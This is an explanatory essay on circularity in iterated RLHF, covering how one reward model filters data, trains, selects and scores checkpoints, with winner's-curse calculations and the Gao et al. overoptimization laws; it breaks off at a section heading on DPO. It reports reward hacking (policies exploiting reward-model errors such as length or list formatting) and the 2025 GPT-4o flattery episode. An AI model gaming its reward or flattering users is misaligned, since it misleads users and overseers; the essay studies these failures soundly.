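# When a reward model selects the checkpoints it also scores: circularity in iterated preference training

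## Where a reward model enters training, and when that becomes circular

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for turning a language model that continues text into one that answers requests the way people want. It uses a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Developers use this network because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training needs far more judgements than people can supply. They can also use its scores to filter data, choose between versions of a model and report results, so a flaw in the reward model can affect all of these steps.

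*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the recipe, which OpenAI used to train its assistant InstructGPT in three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that hired labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. Second, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from these rankings, each of which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Third, the policy (the language model in training) answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored every answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

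The last two steps can repeat. Labellers compare answers from the newest policy, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and a new policy trains against it. Each cycle is called a round, and RLHF over several rounds is called iterated RLHF. Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points, and someone has to choose one.

The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Some of that shortfall is ordinary disagreement between people, since the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The models still disagreed with the labeller on more than a quarter of comparisons, and the rest of the argument depends on whether those disagreements are random or lean in one direction.

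### From comparisons to scores

Labellers give choices, and a reward model gives scores. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/1.22, or 82%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. In this example, it is about 0.2 if the labeller picked A and 1.7 if the labeller picked B.

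In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of a reward model's predictions. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score on its own means very little. For example, in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, one reward model gave the preferred answers in one public dataset an average score of 17.06 and those in another an average of −4.23, and the developers warn against ranking the datasets by these averages.

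A policy that trains against a reward model drifts away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. Each answer the trained policy writes has one probability under that policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over many such answers, of the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and its units are called nats. An answer that has become 2.7 times likelier contributes about one nat. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, which is some multiple β of this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model learned from, where the reward model is accurate. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

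Best-of-n sampling needs no reinforcement learning. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Many papers call this rejection sampling, though Lambert uses that name only when developers go on to fine-tune the model on the selected answers. The KL divergence from the starting model has an exact formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses. Choosing from 4 answers gives 0.64 nats, from 16 about 1.8, and from 1,000 about 5.9. The divergence grows slowly because the method only picks among answers the starting model could already write.

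Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective, reward minus β times the divergence, and use the fact that its best possible policy has a simple form: the starting policy's probability for each answer, times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a constant Z that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

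where π is the trained policy, π_ref the starting one, x the prompt and y the answer. Put two such rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and Z cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains depends on the policy alone, so developers can train it straight on preference pairs. The pairs still need labels, however. If a reward model ranks them, or an AI judge (a language model with instructions to compare answers), then the learned scorer has come back in, one step earlier.

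### Four jobs for one model

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists data filtering and selecting among answers at inference time as uses of reward models, alongside RLHF. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) adds that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same task, judging the quality of outputs, but that the researchers who study them mostly work separately. Four uses of reward models matter for circularity.

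Suppose a team trains an assistant to answer questions about home repairs. Its labellers preferred numbered steps, usually for good reason, but the reward model learned to add one point to any answer in numbered steps, whether or not the steps help. The reward model is otherwise sound, and the team uses it for all four jobs.

1. Labelling or filtering data. The team samples eight answers per question and fine-tunes on the one with the highest score. Numbered answers crowd into the data.
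2. Supplying the training signal. PPO makes high-scoring answers likelier, and numbering the steps is the cheapest point on offer.
3. Selecting checkpoints. The team keeps the saved copy with the highest average score. Between two copies of equal quality, the one with more numbered lists wins.
4. Reporting quality. The average score has risen by 1.2 points. For a typical question the Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a 77% chance of beating the old model.

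If the old model never numbered its steps and the new one always does, one point of the gain comes from the bonus. The remaining 0.2 points correspond to a 55% chance. Nothing in the pipeline would reveal the 55%, though a plumber reading thirty pairs of answers might well notice a problem.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) compared their new training method with DPO and two others. They used one open reward model, ArmoRM, for all four jobs in their chat experiments. ArmoRM ranked the preference pairs for the methods that need pairs and provided the numerical reward for those that use one. Each method had 54 training runs per model and dataset, with five saved checkpoints per run. The researchers used ArmoRM's scores on a validation set to choose which checkpoint to keep, then included its scores on a separate test set in their results.

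Matrenok and colleagues followed a more careful protocol than much of the field. They kept validation and test prompts separate, and they selected checkpoints with ArmoRM partly because selecting on AlpacaEval 2 would have biased the benchmark they used as an outside check. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a GPT-4 model. The two measures agreed on large changes, but not always on small ones. When fine-tuning on a poor dataset lowered the ArmoRM score, the AlpacaEval win rate also fell. But with a Mistral model and one of the datasets, SimPO narrowly came last of the four methods on ArmoRM's length-adjusted score and second on AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate, more than three points ahead of the last method.

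### Three ways the loop closes

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines a related problem, circular analysis or "double dipping", as using the same data first to select something and then to draw conclusions about it. Fresh data solves that problem, but when a team reuses a reward model, fresh data doesn't change the model or remove its errors. A pipeline is circular when the score used to check a decision shares its errors with the score used to make it.

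In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra argue that the reward model, policy training and final evaluation are separate parts of RLHF, which developers assume agree without having shown it. They warn that these parts "quickly become contaminated with each other and correlated" unless researchers hold some of them fixed.

One loop occurs within a single training round, when the same model selects checkpoints and scores them. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen AI judge to mark answers to questions about scientific documents against a checklist. The judge's marks served as the training reward and determined model selection on a validation set. The same judge also produced the headline result, 71.7% of the available marks on a test set of new questions. The policy's improvement over its base model on four reasoning benchmarks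 deserves more weight than the 71.7%, because it is evidence from outside the loop.

An evaluation described as "external" can still be circular. During the last stage of training, *Rufus-Air* tracked a score on prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard v2 and called it an external diagnostic. The prompts came from outside that stage's training set, but the score came from the same reward model that training was maximizing. For its results, the paper used the benchmark's own win rates, which rose from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. InstructGPT also changed evaluators. It chose its SFT checkpoint by reward score, which risked a winner's curse (the best of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate), but used human labellers to evaluate the final models. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), from a job-search project, calls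 the danger of using the same judge for training and evaluation "trainer-evaluator inflation". In that project, a Qwen model judged answers during training, and a larger Llama model with a different marking scheme gave the main evaluation.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes another loop, which runs across rounds. In round k, the policy from round k − 1 generates pairs of answers, a labeller picks the better answer in each pair, a new reward model is trained on those picks, and a new policy is trained against that reward model. The previous round's reward model shaped the policy that generated the answers, so it influences the new reward model's training data. This need not be circular, because the old reward model affects which answers people see but not which ones they choose.

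The fresh comparisons help correct the reward model. After training, the policy writes answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, so the reward model's scores for them are unreliable. Wolf and colleagues explain that new labels bring such answers into the reward model's training data. If the home-repair team shows its labellers the new policy's answers, they might see numbered steps for changing a light bulb next to a plain sentence and pick the sentence. The next reward model would then give numbered steps a smaller bonus.

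This repair can fail in two ways. If the policy now writes every answer as a numbered list, no pair compares a list with a plain sentence, so the labellers cannot correct the reward model's errors about lists. The process becomes fully circular if the team saves money by having the old reward model label the new pairs, because that model's errors then enter the new training data.

The loop is tightest when the model in training is also the judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes self-rewarding training, in which one model writes several answers, scores them, and trains on pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The judge then changes along with the policy, so there is no fixed judge to recalibrate. Many of these systems still begin with supervised training and use prompts that people wrote and judging formats that people defined.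 How far to trust such a loop depends on how much of that human input remains. The policy in ordinary DPO does not label its own pairs, so training is not circular in this way if people label them, although the subtitle of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

### Overfitting and overoptimization

Machine learning researchers usually guard against misleading results by testing a model on data it never trained on. This catches overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning a general pattern, because results improve on the training prompts but get worse on new ones.

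Overoptimization is different, and Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, states the difference directly: the policy really does get better at raising the reward model's score, on the validation set too, while the score comes apart from what users want. It is a fault in the measurement. A little notation makes it plain. Write the score of an answer as

score = true quality + shared error + noise

where the shared error is something like the home-repair team's one-point bonus. Averaging over N new prompts shrinks the typical size of the noise in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus applies to new questions just as it did to old ones, so its average stays at one point whether the team tests on a hundred questions or a million. Bhattarai and colleagues concede the same limit for their checklist. Spreading a mark over many criteria averages out independent mistakes by the judge, but systematic ones survive.

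To detect overoptimization, a team needs a second source of judgement whose errors differ from the reward model's, either people or at least a reward model trained on other comparisons. Gao and colleagues measured it using a larger reward model in place of people. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, do something similar for creative writing. Small AI judges label fresh pairs of stories from the current policy for DPO, and a separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator, which is not used directly in training, rates the results. In one run, the policy's rating from that evaluator rose to 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. The evaluator's ratings showed this decline even though the separation is only partial: the small judges learned from the evaluator's labels, and all the models come from one family. The evaluator matches readers' votes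 on 79% of held-out story pairs.

A second signal helps less when it has the same bias as the first. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The offline benchmark results were good, and testers who compared the new version with the old one preferred it. Expert testers had said that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery.

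## InstructGPT: choosing checkpoints by reward score

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models by reward score because validation loss, the usual measure, no longer tracked human ratings. Validation loss is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the exact answers that labellers wrote for prompts outside the training set. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The models were overfitting by validation loss after the first epoch, but longer training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers.

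A likely explanation is that validation loss penalizes a model for being confident in wording that differs from the labeller's. If the model gives the labeller's next word a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6, and at 0.1% it is 6.9. A model trained on the same demonstrations many times grows more confident in its own phrasing, so the loss can rise even while its answers get better, and someone reading them would notice only the improvement.

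The researchers tried seven learning rates (the size of each training step) for the two smaller models and five for the largest, along with different numbers of epochs. They made the final choice by reward score on validation prompts, because this score had predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. That evidence came from people's judgements, so the selection rule had at least some support from outside the reward model.

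OpenAI applied the same rule to models it compared with InstructGPT. It fine-tuned its largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. With FLAN, the reward score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and OpenAI used the checkpoint with the highest score, at 896,000 examples. It chose a T0 checkpoint in the same way from two training runs. It also used the reward score to choose a prompt for plain GPT-3. Two authors each spent an hour looking for opening text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and each submitted their two best attempts. OpenAI used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward score.

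Choosing SFT checkpoints by reward score was fairly safe. The reward model had been trained mostly on comparisons between answers from SFT policies, with only some from PPO policies, so the checkpoints' answers resembled its training data. The match was probably looser for FLAN and T0, which lean towards classification and question answering, tasks that made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for.

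Selection also does little to exploit the reward model's errors. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints happens once and conveys at most four bits of information about how the reward model scores answers, whereas PPO used a new score for each of 256,000 answers.

### Where people took over

The reward model made some of the decisions in OpenAI's pipeline, and people or ordinary losses made the others.

| Decision | What settled it |
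|---|---|
| SFT models: learning rate and number of epochs | Reward score |
| FLAN and T0 baselines: which checkpoint | Reward score |
| Opening text for plain GPT-3 | Reward score |
| Starting models for reinforcement learning: learning rate | Loss on demonstrations and on general text |
| Training signal for PPO | Reward score, with a KL penalty |
| Final PPO models | Human ratings from 1 to 7 |
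| Main results | Human preferences on new customers' prompts |

Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's reinforcement learning from separate models, not from the SFT models selected by reward score. They trained these starting models for two epochs on the demonstrations, mixed with 10% general text of the kind used to train GPT-3, and picked learning rates that gave low losses on both kinds of text. If the reward model favoured the wrong SFT checkpoint, that mistake could therefore affect InstructGPT's weights only indirectly, through the comparison data. SFT policies wrote most of the answers in the comparisons, but people decided which answers were better.

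InstructGPT was right to switch to human ratings for the final PPO models. PPO trains a policy to raise the reward score, so the score is least trustworthy for choosing between the resulting models. The two measures may already have diverged. When the researchers gave general text more weight during PPO on their smallest model, the reward score on validation prompts fell, but human ratings hardly depended on the exact weight. Perhaps the reward score reflected differences that people did not care about, or perhaps the ratings were too noisy to show a small decline.

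For the main results, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Splitting by customer is stricter than splitting by prompt, because one customer may send many versions of the same request. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the winning opening text 71% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the largest SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons, whereas they preferred FLAN to that SFT model in 29.8% and T0 in 26.8%.

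A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. This makes it unlikely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of some 40 contractors, although the researchers call the experiment preliminary. The standard also changed between training and testing, as labellers put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for the reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A policy that had only learned to produce answers the reward model scored highly would have had some trouble meeting the second standard.

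These safeguards do not cover errors that the labellers share with the reward model. Both groups of labellers came from the same vendors. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a question had a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may therefore have rewarded hedging, and the reward model learned to do the same. More labellers with the same instructions would probably make the same mistake. The researchers noticed the hedging by using the model themselves.

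The InstructGPT project also had a problem with a learned scorer on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Specially trained language models can mark the answers automatically, but these marks overstated the gains of the PPO models. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing this out. The main text reports human evaluations instead.

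### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose a team has K checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest average reward score. The score of checkpoint k is

$$S_k = \mu + q_k + e_k + n_k$$

μ is the average score over all the checkpoints, including any error they share. The other terms are specific to checkpoint $k$. $q_k$ is how much better it really is than the average, $e_k$ is how much more the reward model overrates it than the others, and $n_k$ is noise from testing on a limited number of prompts. For the home-repair team, the bonus for numbered steps belongs in μ if every checkpoint numbers its steps equally often. If some do it more than others, the difference goes into $e_k$.

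Assume that the three specific terms are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_n$. The scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_S = \sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

and the winner's expected lead over the average is $\kappa_K \sigma_S$, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the same quantity for systems that repeatedly revise themselves and keep the best-scoring revision. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. It grows slowly, and reaches only 2.51 for 100.

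The remaining question is how much of that lead is quality. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this, which in the notation used here is

$$E[q_k \mid S_k] = (S_k - \mu)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

The real part of a lead is the lead times quality's share of the variance. The formula holds because the best prediction of one normal variable from another is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the predictor's variance. The covariance of $q_k$ with $S_k$ is $\sigma_q^2$, because the other terms are independent of quality. Animal and plant breeders have long used the same rule. If a breeder keeps only the tallest plants, their offspring retain only the inherited share of the extra height.

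Gao and colleagues call the loss "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their formula is exact when true quality and error are independent and both normally distributed. It is approximately correct when quality is normally distributed and the error is small and bounded.

In a hypothetical case with 16 independent checkpoints, the standard deviations are 0.10 reward points for true quality, 0.08 for reward-model error, and 0.02 for sampling noise. That amount of sampling noise is plausible for a validation set the size of InstructGPT's supervised one, which has 1,653 prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts, their average over that many prompts has a standard error of about 0.02.

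The variances are 0.0100 for quality, 0.0064 for reward-model error and 0.0004 for noise, which add up to 0.0168. The square root is 0.130, and multiplying by 1.77 gives the winner an expected lead of 0.229 points. Quality accounts for 59.5% of the variance, reward-model error for 38.1% and noise for 2.4%, so about 0.136 of the lead comes from real quality, 0.087 from reward-model error and 0.005 from noise.

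The Bradley-Terry formula converts these leads into win rates against an average checkpoint, if the difference is about the same on every prompt. A lead of 0.229 corresponds to a win rate of 55.7%, but people comparing the answers would prefer those from the winning checkpoint 53.4% of the time.

Suppose the team now scores the winner again on new prompts. The noise from the original prompts disappears on average, but the lead is still about 0.223, or 55.6%. A second reward model that took no part in the selection, and whose errors are independent of the first one's, would on average give a lead of 0.136.

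Two reward models trained on the same labellers' judgements are unlikely to have independent errors. If their errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.5, half of the 0.087 remains and the lead under the second model is 0.180. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as a reason why simulation results might not carry over to real settings.

The balance is very different when the test set is small and the scoring is reliable. In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The questions had definite answers and needed no reward model, so the false part of a gain came from the choice of questions. The final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had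 256.

Hu and Tang also tested the variance-share formula by picking the best rewrite on one part of a question set and measuring its lead on the rest. Across nine settings, the formula's prediction of the real share of the lead was off by 0.064 on average, or by 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of effects. The normal version was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous, because those rewrites increased the variance in quality without making the good ones easier to tell apart. The same could happen with checkpoints. Some of InstructGPT's PPO runs diverged at high learning rates, and a team that included such runs in $\sigma_q$ would overestimate how reliable its reward score is.

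Hu and Tang estimate the share from the scores alone, using how much candidates' results vary from question to question, and shrink the winner's lead accordingly. With 16 questions, this brought the winners' average advantage within 0.6 points of the true figure, compared with 5.0 points before. With a reward model, the method would remove only the noise, because an error that recurs on every prompt can't be distinguished from quality in the scores. In the example, the estimated lead would fall only from 0.229 to 0.223.

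Finding the 59.5% takes many outside judgements. About 900 human comparisons would give a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish 53.4% from an even split. Distinguishing 55.7% from 53.4% with the same confidence would take about 1,900. These counts are for a single pair of models, so it is easy to see why OpenAI used a reward model to sort through the SFT runs and saved its labellers for the end.

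### Checkpoints that resemble one another

Independence is a reasonable assumption for 16 checkpoints from separate training runs, but a poor one for checkpoints saved along a single run, which have similar weights and give similar answers. Anything the checkpoints have in common shifts all their scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. If some component of the scores has a correlation of ρ between each pair of checkpoints, only a fraction 1 − ρ of that component's variance affects the choice.

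The lead shrinks when all three components have the same correlation, but its composition changes only when the correlations differ. The table uses the same standard deviations as before.

| Correlation between checkpoints | Winner's lead | Real quality | Reward-model error | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 in all three | 0.162 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.004 |
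| 0.9 in quality, 0.5 in reward-model error, 0 in noise | 0.120 | 0.026 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 in quality, 0.9 in reward-model error, 0 in noise | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

If the checkpoints are nearly equal in quality but differ in how the reward model misjudges them, only 22% of the winner's lead is real. This would happen to the home-repair team if its later checkpoints numbered their steps more often than its earlier ones but were no more helpful. Answer length could have the same effect. Gao and colleagues saw policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers after optimization, even where people would have preferred short ones.

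If the checkpoints differ in quality but the reward model misjudges them all in much the same way, 83% of the lead is real and the choice is a good one. However, the shared error is still in every checkpoint's score, and all of it distorts the result if the team compares the winner with an outside model that never numbers its steps. Hu and Tang include a similar shared error in their model, which doesn't affect the ranking of candidates but shifts the reported gain. Their error averages out to zero over fresh sets of questions, but a reward model's bias does not.

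### A good choice with an inflated score

In the original example, the team overstates its winner's value but still does well by selecting it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes the winner's curse from regret. The winner's curse is how far the selected option's estimated value exceeds its true value. Regret is what the decision-maker loses by not picking the best option, so it depends only on which option was picked.

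A perfect judge choosing among the 16 checkpoints would gain 0.177 points over the average. Choosing by reward model score gains 0.136 points, or 77% of that, so the expected regret is 0.040. The reported gain is 1.7 times the actual gain, an overstatement of 0.093 points.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training language models with reinforcement learning, gives a real example of this. The team had been choosing checkpoints on 36 questions, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. When they retested with 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The version they had ranked best in its family was still the best.

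Selection is more trustworthy when the candidates really differ. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between models can only reduce the bias from selecting the winner, because the winner is less likely to be decided by luck. In the 16-checkpoint example, if all the checkpoints were equally good, the winner would still lead by 0.146 points, all of it false. The false part of the lead is 0.093 with the original spread in quality of 0.10, and drops to 0.039 with a spread of 0.30.

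Choosing by reward score was probably more reliable for InstructGPT's SFT models than for its FLAN checkpoints. Longer SFT training had improved both human ratings and reward scores, so the candidates probably differed usefully in quality. The FLAN reward score had levelled off, so the top-scoring checkpoint may have ranked first largely because of error, though the choice mattered little when the checkpoints were nearly equal.

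An error in choosing these baseline checkpoints would have made InstructGPT look better by comparison, but the effect was probably small. If the regret was 0.040 points, as in the example, the best SFT checkpoint would have beaten the chosen one about 51% of the time. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT baseline corresponds to a gap of about one point, 25 times as large. If the reward score predicted human preferences for the FLAN and T0 baselines as well as it did for the SFT models, using it was also fairer to those baselines than using validation loss would have been.

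Under the variance-share formula, a higher reward score always means higher expected quality, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues found that this fails under stronger optimization. In their simulations, where InstructGPT's reward model stood in for the human labellers, true reward at first rose with the measured score, then fell. Independent normal errors cannot produce that decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to policies moving away from the answers their reward models were trained on. That danger is much smaller when a team is only choosing among SFT checkpoints.

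## The gold reward model experiments: measuring overoptimization

Training with PPO exploits a reward model's errors far more than choosing among a few SFT checkpoints does. If that training goes on long enough, a rising reward score can stop meaning better answers. Using human labellers to find out when this happens would be very expensive, because the differences are small and researchers would have to measure them at many points in training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller proxy reward models to predict which answers it scored higher.

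Most of the experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations. The policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. The researchers trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on nine-tenths of these synthetic comparisons and used the rest to check them. They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the answers' gold scores. Because the gold scores had no influence on this optimization, the researchers could use them to tell when it had stopped helping.

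Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means the average answer has improved by half a standard deviation.

### Two laws and their peaks

The researchers plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root behaves like a distance. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed

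$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods and between proxies. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α accounts for the improvement and β for the decline.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the score is back to zero and the selected answers are no better than the starting policy's. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is β times that distance. The score returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues do not expect this formula to hold near d = 0, where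 its slope is infinite.

This example uses illustrative values for best-of-n, with α = 1.0 and β = 0.25. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats. The matching n satisfies ln n − (n − 1)/n = 4. The fraction is close to 1, so ln n is close to 5 and n is about 147. The table also assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. In the real experiments, it rose roughly linearly.

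| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Going from 147 candidates to 60,000 raises the proxy score by more than half and throws away a third of the real improvement.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get a similar effect. With α at 0.55 and β at 0.20, again for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.15 when d = 5.75, a KL divergence of 33 nats. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

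Both curves are fairly flat near the top, whatever the coefficients. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence leaves the gold score 9% below its peak with best-of-n and 5% below with reinforcement learning. Going to twice the ideal leaves it 17% and 8% below, respectively, so a team that is unsure where the peak lies loses less by stopping early.

### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker: when fitted to the early part of each run, it extended well to the rest, but the researchers had already seen such data when they chose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the score a real team can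 see.

Larger proxies were more resistant to overoptimization. With 90,000 training comparisons each, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same at every size and only β fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak because β appears in an exponent in the peak's formula. In the example above, cutting β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 33 nats to 61 and raises its height from 1.15 to 1.41.

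More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Making four passes through a small dataset instead of one didn't change the gold score, while making one pass through four times as much data raised it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

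The KL penalty, the standard defence against overoptimization, acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues had switched it off in their other PPO runs. When they varied it, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, choosing the strength of the penalty requires the same outside information as choosing when to stop training.

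### Why the training reward cannot choose its own stopping point

Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. Each checkpoint therefore tends to have a higher proxy score than the one before, so a team that selects by proxy score will usually keep the last checkpoint or one close to it.

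If a run with the reinforcement learning coefficients from the example saves ten checkpoints at equal intervals up to d = 12, the fifth has the highest gold score, 1.15. The tenth has the highest proxy score, so the proxy would select it, although its gold score is 0.64. More validation prompts would only make this wrong choice more certain, because they reduce sampling noise, and only that noise might have let an earlier checkpoint win. This supports OpenAI's switch to human ratings for InstructGPT's final PPO models.

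Waiting for the proxy score to level off is no better, because optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always keeps improving that model's score, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Capping the proxy score has problems too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that holds the proxy score near a threshold, and the gold score kept changing while the proxy score stayed there. Collecting new labels on the latest policy's answers can help, an approach Wolf and colleagues tested over repeated rounds in simulation.

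### Why the fall needs more than random error

Under the variance-share formula, independent and normally distributed errors slow progress but don't reverse it. Gao and colleagues see the effect of these errors in α, which is smaller than the slope of the proxy score (1.0 compared with 1.2 in the best-of-n example).

Independent errors can cause a dip if they are rare and large. Suppose that a proxy is perfect except for a glitch that adds ten points to one answer in a hundred, regardless of quality. A best-of-16 sample usually contains no glitched answers, and the expected gold score of the winner is about 1.5. A best-of-100 sample contains at least one glitched answer 63% of the time, and a glitched answer then wins, so the expected gold score drops to about 1.1. It can't drop below zero, the average for all answers, because when two answers have the same error, the better one is always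 at least as likely to win.

The best-of-n law has no such floor, and under it the gold score falls below its starting value once d exceeds α/β. A fall that deep requires errors that favour bad answers. Such errors can appear once the policy drifts away from the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns that length is good. Optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length makes them worse, and no comparison in the training data covers them.

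### The same hump in DPO

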